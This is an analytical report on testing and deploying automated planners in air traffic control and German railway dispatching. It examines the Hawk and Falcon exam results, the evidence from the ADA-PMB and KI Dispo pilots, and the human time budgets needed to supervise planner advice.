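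This level of agreement is reasonable for a panel but modest for a single instructor. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how averaging improves reliability, the mean score of seven such instructors would have a reliability of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for one. In the exam, only one instructor grades each run. The assessor's review makes up for some of this, but a one-grade difference on a single run could easily be due to which instructor graded it.

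The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, which answers the worry that they would not know how to assess software. This consistency doesn't show that good grades predict safe operation, since seven instructors could all miss the same fault.

### Results for Hawk and Falcon

Both agents took the exam in January 2025. The developers then revised Hawk, which took it again in August. The table shows the assessor's final judgements.

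| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon uses an evolution strategy, which generates random variations of a plan and draws the next batch from around the best ones. It passed coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint in the problem. It received lower grades than Hawk for controlling because it looks for highly optimised paths, whereas instructors teach orderly, repeatable ones. Hawk's rules came partly from interviews with controllers, so its technique was easier to recognise.

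Hawk's improvement followed directly from the written feedback. In January, three aircraft missed their exit levels, one of them badly enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor also found that Hawk's short-term plans did not always take the wider situation into account. The developers gave more priority to exit levels and made Hawk identify conflicts earlier, so that it could position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed level, and the assessor noted the early positioning. That observation is the main evidence of a real improvement, because it matches a change the developers had made. The count alone would be weak evidence, because even if Hawk's error rate had not changed, all three misses would have fallen in January one time in eight.

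Computing power also affected the January results. Richard Cannon of NATS explains in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the real-time exam. He does not name the agent. He attributes its poor long-term planning and its failure to this limit, and considers the underlying design sound. He may be right about the planning, but controllers also have to decide in real time, so an agent that needs a faster computer to plan well should fail the exam. Cannon expected the agent to retake the exam later in the year. Carvell and colleagues report a second attempt only for Hawk.

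### Maintaining and ensuring separation

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor recorded no loss of separation for either. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. For Hawk, the assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk had tried to correct by adding headings afterwards.

A controller maintains separation if the aircraft in fact stay far enough apart. To ensure separation, the controller must use the fail-safe technique described earlier and issue clearances that work for any plausible wind, climb rates and pilot response times.

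Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 30,000 feet, and the pilot of another at 26,000 feet wants to climb to 34,000. The two aircraft will come within five nautical miles of each other in four minutes.

| Clearance for the lower aircraft | If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute | If it climbs at 1,200 feet a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Climb to 34,000 feet | Passes 31,000 feet after 2.5 minutes, so separation holds | Only 800 feet above the other after four minutes, so separation is lost |
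| Climb to 29,000 feet, then wait | Stays at least 1,000 feet below | Stays at least 1,000 feet below |

If the aircraft climbs fast, both clearances maintain separation and would score equally on a count of separation losses. But only the clearance to 29,000 feet ensures separation regardless of the climb rate. With that clearance, the aircraft burns some extra fuel and the controller has to give a second instruction once the two aircraft have passed.

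Hawk's late headings are a fault for the same reason. Until the pilots received the headings, the aircraft were flying on an unsafe clearance, and a radio failure then would have left them on it.

### What three half-hour runs can prove

Three runs without a loss of separation give an upper limit of about two losses an hour, by the zero-failure bound explained earlier. That rate is far too high for any sector to operate. An agent that averaged one loss an hour would still have a 22% chance of completing all three runs without a loss.

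Expert grading provides more information from the same 90 minutes because instructors also record the mistakes that come before a loss of separation. Hawk's six failures to ensure separation amount to four an hour. If they were independent, the 95% range for the true rate is about 1.5 to 8.7 an hour, which is high enough to show that Hawk isn't ready. If one such failure in 100 led to an actual loss, Hawk would lose separation about once every 25 hours, although the exam would usually show no losses. Nobody has measured that fraction, so the grades can't yet be used to estimate the accident risk.

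The exam therefore provides much stronger grounds for rejecting an agent than for approving one. Even if Hawk had been satisfactory in everything, the same upper limit would have applied, so a pass would justify only longer and harder tests.

Expert opinion is harder to use without this structure. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe an earlier trial in which an agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London. Controllers directed the traffic above that range and then commented on the agent's performance. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the article gives no grades or criteria for checking this.

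Outsiders can't repeat the official exam because its exercises are confidential. Project Bluebird plans to release an open sector with its own test scenarios, and its *BluebirdATC* already offers an open-source simulator with environments for training agents. Open scenarios would make agents easier to compare, but developers could tune an agent to them, so examiners would still need some confidential exercises.

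### The project's learned agent

In its public description, *Project Bluebird*, NATS refers to AI agents that "have learnt about real-world air traffic scenarios". The agents that took the exam had not learned in this sense, and no exam result for a learned agent appears to have been published.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an undated case study, describes what it calls a plausible future scenario, in which a learned agent has passed Machine Basic Training and is starting a supervised trial on live traffic. The agent is still at the stage of simulation research, but the case study explains this only after describing the scenario, so readers could mistake the trial for a real one.

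The real agent has a much simpler task. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained a small neural network to guide two Boeing 757s through an artificial sector. Both fly at 30,000 feet, and the network can turn either one left or right by 10 degrees or do nothing. A reward for following the route competes with penalties for frequent instructions and for unsafe paths. The safety penalty is

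(D/150 − 1) × e^(−(m/5)²)

where D is the present distance between the aircraft in nautical miles, up to 150, and m is how close they would come if they continued as instructed. For aircraft on a collision course (m = 0), the penalty is −0.33 at a distance of 100 nautical miles and −0.8 at 30. If they would instead pass 10 nautical miles apart, it is almost zero. The network therefore loses reward whenever it leaves a conflict to be solved later, which is a simple version of having to ensure separation. It is only a simple version because m comes from a single predicted path, with no allowance for a slow turn or an unexpected wind.

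The network has to choose the 10-degree turn seven times to match a controller's single instruction to "turn right 70 degrees". The developers therefore use a method they call action-stacking, in which they freeze the simulation while the network decides, let it choose repeatedly, and combine identical turns into one instruction. On a version of the task without the safety penalty, this cut the average number of instructions per half-hour run from 14.5 to 7.2.

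With the safety penalty, the network lost separation in one of 100 test runs. A second network, which could choose any turn up to 90 degrees directly, did so in nine. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two networks were equally safe. But the comparison includes only one trained network of each kind, and retraining them could change the result.

One loss in 50 simulated hours gives a 95% upper limit of about one in ten hours. That looks far better than the limit for Hawk and Falcon, but the task involved only two aircraft and no climbs or descents. The successful network also issued an average of 81 instructions per run to the two aircraft, or one every 22 seconds. Its developers had set a target of fewer than 30 per aircraft, and an instructor would very probably mark down its controlling.

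### The Future Capabilities Agent

Project Bluebird's planned Future Capabilities Agent, called Mallard, is rules-based too. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided lanes. Each route has a lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side of its centreline, so the two lanes are seven nautical miles apart. The navigation standard keeps every aircraft within one nautical mile of its lane, which leaves at least five between aircraft in opposite lanes. Mallard can then choose among a few lanes, levels and speeds instead of dozens of headings. It works as follows:

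1. It draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft, ignoring the others.
2. It simulates the next hour in the digital twin with different winds and pilot delays. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives another instruction.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and tries remedies in an order set with the help of controllers, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes or sending one lower.
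4. It simulates the whole sector again and treats any new conflict in the same way. After three changes in a row without success, it goes back and tries a different remedy.
5. It issues each clearance when the aircraft reach the right positions. If no plan works, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

The 15 minutes of silence in step 2 directly test whether Mallard's clearances ensure separation, the standard Hawk has failed twice. This makes the design promising, but there is little evidence for it so far. Controllers who went through example scenarios found Mallard's reasoning familiar, and it resolved conflicts in early tests on a few practice exercises. Kent and colleagues have not yet tested it on the full exam.

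Mallard may be too slow. At the twin's speed of about 50 times real time, simulating an hour would take 72 seconds, yet Mallard is supposed to repeat its cycle every few seconds. With five remedies per conflict, the worst case is 156 such simulations. Kent and colleagues report no running times. Mallard would need a faster simulator or many computers working in parallel. A shorter planning horizon would also save time, but it could bring back the weakness that Cannon described.

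The exam would also be less independent for Mallard than for Hawk. Mallard checks its plans in the same twin that the examiners use, so the exam might not reveal a plan that relied on an error in the twin.

### Human exams and software errors

A more general objection is that the exam is designed for human kinds of error. An instructor can learn a lot about a trainee from three exercises because people generalise in familiar ways. Someone who correctly handles an aircraft approaching from just left of directly behind will also handle one approaching from just right. But the advice from the ACAS Xu networks described earlier could switch from a left turn to a right turn at the point directly behind. No instructor would think to test a person for this, and three exercises would be unlikely to reveal it by accident.

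The exam could also be unfair to Falcon. Instructors prefer techniques they recognise, so Falcon may have lost marks partly for being unusual. But recognisable technique is useful, since a controller may have to take over halfway through a plan.

Experienced controllers do notice some errors that a person would be unlikely to make. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers commented aloud while watching both agents on a display that showed which other aircraft each agent was taking into account. They noticed two faults in Hawk that a count of losses of separation would have missed. Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a concern, although it was catching up at only 12 knots. At that rate, aircraft ten nautical miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the five-mile minimum. Hawk also kept another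 aircraft on instructed headings when it could have returned to its own route, which baffled the controllers.

The objection is weaker for Hawk, because its developers can read its rules and look for the gap that led to an odd decision. It is much stronger for a learned planner, whose behaviour may change abruptly between two situations that look alike to an instructor. The case study of the imaginary trial raises the question of whether the exam needs adapting for such agents, and it probably does. Examiners could run many variations of each exercise, have a program check after every clearance whether separation was ensured, and give instructors the worst and strangest runs to grade. They would also need many more traffic patterns, since variations of the same three exercises add little.

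## Pilots on working networks

Hawk and Falcon were tested in a simulator, but German dispatchers already receive advice from planning software about running trains. Two of Deutsche Bahn's three dispatching programmes are in use in control rooms. ADA-PMB, the classical optimiser described earlier, advises dispatchers at DB InfraGO, the infrastructure manager. KI Dispo, a learned planner, advises dispatchers at DB Regio, the group's regional passenger operator. The third, CTMS, is still a prototype. Staff decide whether to follow the advice, so a pilot tests their judgement and the communication between control rooms as well as the planner.

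### What ADA-PMB calculates

Trackopedia reports that ADA-PMB generates recommendations every minute. Each run starts with a snapshot of the traffic. The operations centre supplies the track layout, the position of every signal and stopping point, closed sections, the timetable, the trains' latest reported positions and the routes the interlocking has already set. Zieger and Richta explain that the program uses these data to work out which routes each train could take, which routes exclude one another and how fast each train could run.

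Speed adds many options. The model must allow a train to stop at any main signal and start again, so it needs separate speed profiles for running through, braking to a stop and accelerating from a stop. In Zieger and Richta's example, a single route between two main signals has ten profiles. Six such sections in a row would give one train a million combinations if each profile could be chosen freely. Many of these are impossible, since a train that has stopped at a signal can't enter the next section at full speed, but plenty remain.

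The solver chooses each train's path, its speed profiles and its place in the order of trains on each section. Zieger and Richta describe the objective as the total delay at "customer stops", taking train priorities into account. If the priorities act as weights, the solver minimises

Σ wᵢ × Lᵢₛ

over all trains i and stops s, where Lᵢₛ is the delay of train i at stop s and wᵢ is that train's priority. The constraints keep each path continuous, allow enough running time, make trains call at their scheduled stops and keep them in a workable order.

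The solver does not always reach the required 10% gap within its time limit. Zieger and Richta's example of a quality target is that at least 90% of peak runs should reach it in time. At one run a minute, that target would still allow six runs an hour to miss the gap and produce no new advice.

A model of the whole network would be far too large, so DB InfraGO runs separate copies of the program for separate areas. This can cause bad advice at the boundaries. In one of Zieger and Richta's examples, the plan for area A lets one train overtake another, but the plan for area B is still based on the old order and keeps an opposing train waiting too long. The copies therefore pass on the planned times of trains about to cross a boundary. Nothing passes back, so the plan for area A doesn't account for the delay it causes in area B.

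The solver takes most of its hints from its previous solution and uses the trained hints mentioned earlier only for trains without a usable previous solution. The developers trained the model that supplies these hints on past traffic situations and the solver's recorded answers. In conference slides, Richta (2025), who leads the team behind ADA-PMB, puts the resulting performance gain at up to about 10%.

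The team also trained a model to predict whether two trains should swap places, which was part of the design Richta (2023) presented two years earlier in *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit*. The model brought no significant gain, possibly because the previous solution already supplied most of the train order, and it is not in use. Some of the hybrid planners described earlier rely on learning for this kind of choice, so the result suggests that a gain on a benchmark may not carry over to another solver.

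### From the solver to the signaller

ADA-PMB gives four main types of advice: which train should overtake another, which should go first where lines merge, where opposing trains should pass on a single track, and which train should change track. Zieger and Richta illustrate the process with train 1234, which is on time, and a faster train, 567, which is three minutes late. The solver finds that 567 should overtake at station X. In the pilots, the advice then goes through these steps:

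1. The program compares the solver's plan with the latest train positions, which may have changed during the calculation, and converts it into a recommendation to overtake at X.
2. A tile appears in a window beside the dispatcher's main control system. It shows the place, the two trains and the time left to arrange the overtaking.
3. The dispatcher finds the trains in the main system and decides whether the advice makes sense.
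4. If it does, the dispatcher phones the signaller responsible for station X.
5. The signaller checks that the trains may use the tracks and sets the routes, which the interlocking checks again.

Staff also have to enter the change separately in the dispatching and signalling systems, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2025).

If reading, checking and phoning takes two minutes per recommendation, a dispatcher facing five conflicts at once finishes the last one after ten minutes, half the usual planning horizon. By then the program has recalculated about ten times, and its advice may have changed. A planner that answered in one second instead of 60 would save about a minute of calculation beforehand but would not shorten those ten minutes. The speed of a learned planner would therefore help little here until the communication improves.

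DB InfraGO plans to remove most of the phone calls by building ADA-PMB into the main control system. A warning symbol will mark the conflict, and the dispatcher will click to accept or reject the proposed overtaking. If the dispatcher accepts, the signaller will see the proposal on screen and can also accept or reject it. The two will need to talk only if they disagree. In September 2025, Richta still presented this as the target design.

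On lines without a dispatcher, ADA-PMB would send its advice straight to the signaller. DB InfraGO began trying this between Munich and Lindau in 2025, the first time signallers had used the program themselves. Because no dispatcher has already considered the plan, the signaller there has to judge whether it is sensible as well as safe.

### From Berlin to mixed traffic

ADA-PMB's predecessor resolved conflicts between two trains at a time, using rules that its developers had agreed with operating staff. *Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB* (Richta, Rittner and Große, 2022) reports that control centres tested this earlier program for a year in 2011 and 2012 and found it useful. DB Netz (now DB InfraGO) never adopted it for dispatching, but has used its algorithms since 2018 to send speed advice to drivers.

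Resolving conflicts between trains one pair at a time can create new conflicts. Suppose a fast train catches up with a slow one. Letting it overtake would delay the slow train by 4 minutes, while keeping it behind would delay the fast train by 5, so a rule that minimises delay for these two trains would let it overtake. But if the slow train then reaches a single-track section late and makes an opposing train wait 6 minutes, the total delay is 10 minutes, compared with 5 if the fast train had stayed behind. Optimising over all three trains would therefore keep the fast train behind.

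The team developed and tested ADA-PMB in the laboratory from 2016, using recorded data from the mixed-traffic line between Offenburg and Basel. The first live pilot followed in October 2020 on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway.

| Start | Site | Train journeys a day | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Berlin S-Bahn, eastern branches | 1,170 | Suburban |
| November 2022 | Frankfurt–Hanau | 500 | Mixed |
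| April 2023 | Stuttgart–Plochingen | 950 | Mixed |
| Mid-2023 | Frankfurt, approach to the Riedbahn line | 2,200 | Mixed |
| October 2023 | Munich S-Bahn, central section | 900 | Suburban |
| October 2024 | Löhne–Bad Bentheim | 760 | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Munich–Lindau | Not given | Not given |
| May 2025 | Hanau–Flieden | 500 | Mixed |

Berlin was a fairly easy place to start because all the trains run at similar speeds. The program recommended track changes, the order of trains at merges, and whether a terminating train should turn round at the platform or in a siding. Richta and colleagues report constructive and positive feedback from the dispatchers, who had helped to design the display. In May 2024 DB InfraGO extended the pilot to nine lines and more than 1,800 journeys a day. Richta's slides from September 2025 list the pilot as ended, without giving a reason.

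The Berlin pilot ran the longest, but its reports contain no delay measurements. Positive feedback shows that dispatchers found the advice sensible, but some may have been shown decisions they would have made anyway. An operator could check this by asking dispatchers to record their own choice before the recommendation appears.

### What the Frankfurt figures measure

The only published measurement comes from the Frankfurt area, where Deutsche Bahn's bottleneck management team examined recommendations for the order in which trains should merge. Trains ran in the recommended order 7,183 times (70% of cases) and in a different order 3,048 times. When they ran in the recommended order, their "relative position", which seems to mean punctuality against the timetable, was about 100 seconds better on average.

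The 70% figure measures how often trains ran in the recommended order, which is not quite how often dispatchers accepted the advice. Two merging trains have only two possible orders, so if dispatchers followed the advice in 40% of cases and matched it by chance in half of the rest, the recommended order would still occur 70% of the time. The actual acceptance rate could be higher or lower than 40%, since dispatchers don't choose at random.

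The 100-second figure comes from live traffic, which makes it more valuable than another simulation, but nobody assigned the recommendations at random. As noted earlier, staff are less likely to carry out recommendations when there are many conflicts at once, and trains probably lose more time then, whatever anyone does.

Suppose three-quarters of the merges happen in quiet traffic, where trains follow the advice 80% of the time, and the rest in heavy traffic, where they follow it 40% of the time. The overall rate is then 70%, as at Frankfurt. Heavy traffic accounts for 14% of the merges where trains followed the advice and 50% of those where they didn't. If trains lost an extra 280 seconds in heavy traffic, the comparison would show a benefit of 100 seconds even if the advice had no effect. Richta describes the figure as a statistical estimate but doesn't say whether it corrects for such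 differences.

Dispatchers may also reject advice because they know something that isn't in the program's data, such as a door fault on a train. In that case, the rejected recommendations would not have had the same benefit as the ones they followed, and pushing acceptance towards 100% could make delays worse.

The effect varied widely between places. It was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station and on the north side of Hanau. The slides associate the weak results with measuring trains at the start or end of their runs. A railway introducing ADA-PMB elsewhere could not assume 100 seconds per merge.

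The measurement is also older than the slides suggest. Richta and Deutsch (2024) reported the same 70% and 100 seconds in *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* in March 2024. The measurement therefore covers none of the three sites that opened later, and only one of the four main types of advice.

DB InfraGO could run a better test cheaply. ADA-PMB would calculate recommendations every day but display them only on randomly chosen days, and DB InfraGO would compare total delay on days with and without the display. The test might take months because punctuality varies a great deal from day to day, but it would measure the effect of showing dispatchers the advice, including any delay the advice causes elsewhere.

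At the end of June 2025, DB InfraGO replaced its regional dispatching systems with a single national one, as Sindl and Schnick report in the October 2025 issue of the railway trade magazine *Deine Bahn*. This will make before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret, because an improvement after that date could come from the new system, ADA-PMB or both.

### Why DB InfraGO chose optimisation

The main reason was DB InfraGO's legal duty not to discriminate between train companies, some of which belong to Deutsche Bahn. Richta and colleagues take this to mean that every dispatching decision must be objectively traceable. They conclude that this rules out most machine learning methods, because nobody can fully explain how a typical trained model reaches a decision.

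An optimiser lets DB InfraGO show the regulator the objective and constraints. The optimality gap is the most a plan can fall short of the best one under those rules. Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, reports that the team disclosed to the Federal Network Agency how ADA-PMB works and reached agreement with the agency. She considers this essential for using the tool more widely.

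A written objective can still be unfair. ADA-PMB counts delay at "customer stops". If this means only stops where passengers board, the total would not include the delay of a freight train that passes through the area without stopping. The program could then hold that train for an hour without adding to the total, unless another constraint prevented this. The model may well deal with such trains, but the published description doesn't explain how. With an optimiser, a freight company can at least ask how its trains are counted and get a definite answer.

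A learned planner could offer some evidence of neutrality too. Its developers could leave train companies' names out of the inputs, then test pairs of situations that differ only in which company runs which train. This would catch direct favouritism but could miss indirect forms, such as a preference for a type of train that only one company operates. DB InfraGO's argument is therefore strong where a regulator demands proof, but weaker where it would accept extensive testing.

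Zieger and Richta add that pure machine learning usually struggles with mixed traffic, where trains differ in speed and braking, but they report no test of this. The Magdeburg planner described earlier handled six classes of train in simulation, so the objection may depend on the method. ADA-PMB itself uses trained hints, so the objection also doesn't rule out all learning.

### KI Dispo

KI Dispo is for a train company's dispatchers, who look after passengers' journeys, vehicles and staff, while ADA-PMB is for the infrastructure manager's dispatchers, who decide the order of trains for all companies. According to Richta and Deutsch, KI Dispo aims to improve passenger punctuality, and ADA-PMB aims to improve overall punctuality on the network.

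The two goals can lead to opposite decisions. On the passing loop, suppose train 1 is 8 minutes late with 50 passengers, and train 2 is on time with 400.

| Decision | Total train delay | Total passenger delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hold train 2 at L | 8 + 8 = 16 minutes | 8 × 50 + 8 × 400 = 3,600 passenger-minutes |
| Let train 2 through first | 20 + 0 = 20 minutes | 20 × 50 = 1,000 passenger-minutes |

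A planner that minimised train delay would hold train 2, while one that minimised passenger delay would let it through. If the trains belonged to different companies, the infrastructure manager would also have to justify making one company's 50 passengers wait for the other's 400. In slides from 2023, Richta proposes that the companies' programs negotiate automatically with the infrastructure manager's, but only as a long-term idea.

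Richta describes KI Dispo's method as reinforcement learning with a neural network in a simulated railway. *Simulation als Baustein für KI Anwendung in der Disposition von digitalen Eisenbahnknoten* (Erdmann, 2022) names the open-source traffic simulator SUMO as a central component. Neither account gives the reward function, so it is unclear how the planner weighs a full train against an empty one.

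Dispatchers also use the simulator in the control room. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* gives the example of a school class that boards slowly, so that two trains will reach a single-track section at the same time. The tool calculates which train should go first, and the dispatcher can fast-forward through the consequences, up to an hour ahead, before deciding.

This makes the simulator's accuracy doubly important. If it underestimates how long the school class takes to board, the planner may recommend the wrong order, and the preview will make that order look good. *Spurplan-4*, a project of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), uses recorded train movements to check and improve the simulation. It also investigates deadlocks that can occur in the simulation during disruptions and after the AI intervenes. The project page doesn't report any such deadlock on the real railway.

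The public record of KI Dispo begins in May 2021, when Global Railway Review's *Deutsche Bahn expands use of artificial intelligence to improve punctuality* reported that dispatchers on Stuttgart's S-Bahn were receiving AI support. By June 2023 the tool was also in use on the Rhine-Main and Munich networks, and Deutsche Bahn planned to add Berlin that year and Hamburg the next. Richta's August 2025 article mentions only Stuttgart and Munich. Its omission of the other networks doesn't prove that they stopped using the tool or never started, but the expansion plans aren't evidence that Berlin or Hamburg deployed it.

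The most prominent result is Deutsche Bahn's claim that the tool avoided 58,000 minutes of delay on the three networks in 2022. Pitane Blue (2023) and RAILTARGET's *AI to Revolutionize Rail Operations in Germany* both repeat the company's figure, so they don't confirm it independently. Neither names KI Dispo when reporting it, but Zieger and Richta cite Deutsche Bahn's 2023 announcement of the expansion as an example of reinforcement learning at DB Regio.

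A total of 58,000 minutes a year is about 159 minutes a day. Spread over just the 900 daily trains on Munich's central section, that would be under 11 seconds per train, and the total also covers two other networks. The benefit could still be worthwhile if it came mostly from a few bad disruptions, where a single good decision can save an hour.

Nobody can directly observe a delay that was avoided, so Deutsche Bahn must have compared the real delays with an estimate of what would have happened without the tool. If that estimate came from the simulator that trained the planner, any error that made the advice look good in training would also inflate the measured benefit. A limited search found no published description of the method.

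Other figures are even weaker evidence. Deine Bahn's *Die Verkehrswende gemeinsam beschleunigen* (2023) gives about 90,000 avoided minutes for 2023, but this was a forecast made during that year. Deutsche Bahn says the tool can compensate for delays of up to eight minutes in Stuttgart, which is a maximum, not an average. It also says that AI could "in theory" make room for 17 more trains a day in each direction on Stuttgart's core route.

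Even a reliable total would not show how much the learned policy contributed, because KI Dispo also warns of conflicts early and lets dispatchers preview the results of a decision. Dispatchers might avoid many of the same delays with those two functions and no recommendations. Deutsche Bahn could test this by giving some shifts the complete tool and others only the warnings and previews.

### Road signals and language-model agents

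Researchers have recently proposed a different kind of planner for transport, built around large language models and similar foundation models. In *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 such systems, published between January 2023 and August 2026. They gave each system one rating for what it could do and another for where its developers had tested it.

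Systems at the top of the capability scale act, observe the effect on traffic and change a later decision as a result. Fourteen systems reached this level. Developers had tested 13 of them only in simulation. The other, a vehicle-driving system, had undergone controlled real-world tests.

| Strongest test setting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Fixed or recorded data | 21 |
| Interactive simulation | 20 |
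| Controlled real-world test | 1 |
| Sustained routine use | 0 |

Four of the 42 systems dealt with signal control and public transport operations. Two chose traffic light phases in a simulator and adjusted later choices to the traffic that resulted. A third gave advice from fixed data. The fourth, TransitGPT, answers questions about public transport timetables by writing programs. Letting it retry after errors raised its accuracy from 74% to 90% with one language model, but answering timetable questions correctly does not improve the bus service itself.

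None of the four included a field test or a comparison that isolated the language model's contribution. Sabir and colleagues recommend using language models to interpret reports, retrieve information and coordinate other tools. They would leave optimisation, hard safety constraints and final authority to specialist programs or accountable people.

Sabir and colleagues do not claim that their review found every study, and they warn against reading its counts as shares of all published systems. One reviewer checked each system against the full text, without an independent second rating. Repeating the classification with the original labels hidden gave the same capability rating for 40 of the 42 systems, however, and the gap between 14 highly capable systems and one real-world test is too large for a few borderline ratings to explain.

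The review leaves out traffic signal controllers that use ordinary reinforcement learning without a foundation model. Street trials of those controllers may therefore exist even though the review includes no field tests. Neither the review nor the German railway pilots can show how well those controllers work.

Any such trial would need a strong classical baseline. Suppose the average wait at a junction is 50 seconds under an old fixed timing plan, 42 seconds after an engineer updates the plan, and 40 seconds under a learned controller. A before-and-after study of the learned controller would show a 10-second saving, although updating the plan alone would save 8 seconds. Other suitable baselines include max-pressure control, a simple rule that favours movements with long queues behind the signal and space ahead, and signals that respond to vehicle detectors. Switching between controllers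 on randomly chosen days would also prevent the effects of a school holiday or nearby roadworks from being mistaken for an improvement.

### Learned and classical planning in service

Deutsche Bahn got its planning tools into the control room by limiting what they are allowed to do. Both German tools give advice and leave people to carry it out, so they would rate low on the capability scale of Sabir and colleagues. But they have worked with real traffic for years, which none of the 42 systems in the review had done.

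| Result | Type of planner | Setting | Who measured it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-PMB: about 100 seconds better at merges | Classical optimiser | Live pilot, analysed afterwards | Deutsche Bahn | Staff may follow advice more often in quiet traffic |
| KI Dispo: 58,000 minutes of delay avoided | Learned planner | Live use, method of estimation unclear | Deutsche Bahn | Early warnings, previews, other changes on the networks |
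| KI Dispo: 17 more trains a day each way | Learned planner | Theoretical | Deutsche Bahn | No extra trains ran |
| Two signal controllers that respond to traffic | Language-model agents | Simulation | Their developers | Parts of the system other than the language model |

These results don't show whether learned or classical planning works better in service. Multiplying ADA-PMB's 7,183 followed recommendations by 100 seconds gives about 12,000 minutes, far fewer than the 58,000 claimed for KI Dispo. But the first figure covers one type of decision around Frankfurt over an unstated period, while the second covers three suburban networks over a year. The tools were also built for different goals, and neither figure is based on a reliable estimate of what would have happened without the advice.

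DB InfraGO chose optimisation largely because of its legal duty to treat train companies equally, without first comparing methods on live traffic. That duty explains why two parts of the same group could reasonably choose different methods. ADA-PMB shows that exact optimisation can be fast enough for live dispatching in areas with up to about 2,200 journeys a day, provided the developers keep each area small and plan 20 to 30 minutes ahead. KI Dispo shows that control rooms can use a learned planner as an adviser, but its published results don't establish how good its advice is.

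The choice of method may matter less to a pilot's success than researchers expect. Richta (2025), in the second part of *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, offers a rule of thumb that IT and organisational change take up 95% of the resources in such projects, and models and algorithms only 5%. Old systems may have incomplete documentation or use data fields in undocumented ways. ADA-PMB also needs a more accurate description of the tracks than dispatchers do, because dispatchers can ignore obvious data errors that would spoil the solver's plan. A learned planner that used live data would require most of the same work.

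Munich would be a good place to compare the two tools directly, because both have been used on its S-Bahn. Deutsche Bahn could give both tools the same live data in shadow running, record their recommendations for the same conflicts, and evaluate the recommendations in a simulator that neither team had used for development. It would have to report train delay and passenger delay separately, since each tool should do better on the measure it was built to improve.

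## Whether human operators can supervise a planner

Both German dispatching tools rely on a person to reject bad advice. This works only if that person has time to look at each recommendation, enough information to judge it and a practical way to stop it. How likely the person is to have all three depends on how the operator and the planner divide the work.

### Approval, veto and delegation

Under approval, the planner recommends an action, which takes effect only after a person agrees. Under a veto, the planner acts unless a person intervenes. Under delegation, the planner acts alone within limits a person has set.

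| Arrangement | What the person must notice | What the person must understand | What the person must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A new recommendation, and any conflict the planner missed | Whether the advice beats the alternatives | Accept or reject it, then carry out the decision | Until the action would come too late |
| Veto | A bad action among many good ones | What the planner is about to do and why | Stop it and supply another plan | Until the planner acts |
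| Delegation | Traffic that no longer fits the limits | How the planner behaves over many decisions | Change the limits or take over | Hours for a review, seconds or minutes for an emergency |

ADA-PMB and KI Dispo both use approval. For railways, Mussi and colleagues also describe a form of delegation in which supervisors review the planner's overall performance and adjust its priorities or delay thresholds. Mallard, the planned air traffic agent, would also work under delegation. However, according to Carvell and colleagues, no system in service automates controllers' decisions.

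Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time needed to carry out the action. They introduce it for power grids, but it also applies to trains. In the four-train deadlock described earlier, train 4 leaves B at minute 11. If phoning the signaller takes two minutes, the dispatcher has to decide to hold the train by minute 9. If checking the advice takes 45 seconds, the dispatcher has to start checking by 8 minutes 15 seconds, so a recommendation that appears at 8 minutes 30 seconds comes too late to help.

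A controller who delegates to a planner has little to do until something goes wrong, and then has very little time to act. Suppose a controller who has not been following the traffic needs five seconds to take in each aircraft. Twelve aircraft would take a minute. In the earlier example of two aircraft approaching head-on, the controller had 91 seconds to get a fast climber moving, so 31 would remain after that minute. With the slow climber the controller had only 11 seconds, enough to take in two of the 12 aircraft.

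### A time budget for approval

Suppose a dispatcher receives 40 recommendations an hour and needs 45 seconds to read each one, find the trains on the main display and decide. Reviewing them takes 30 minutes of every hour, not counting phone calls and other duties.

Recommendations also arrive unevenly, so some have to wait. If they arrive at random and the dispatcher does nothing else, queueing theory gives an average wait of

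ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where s is the checking time and ρ is the share of the hour spent checking.

| Recommendations an hour | Checking time an hour | Average wait before checking starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 60 | 45 minutes | 68 seconds |
| 72 | 54 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 120 | 90 minutes | Grows for as long as the disruption lasts |

The last row shows a disruption that triples the number of recommendations. Even a dispatcher with no other duties can check only 80 an hour, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After 40 minutes, a new recommendation would wait 20 minutes, which is as far ahead as ADA-PMB usually plans. If other duties take up 20 minutes of each hour, the dispatcher can check only 53 recommendations an hour, and the wait reaches 20 minutes after 16 minutes.

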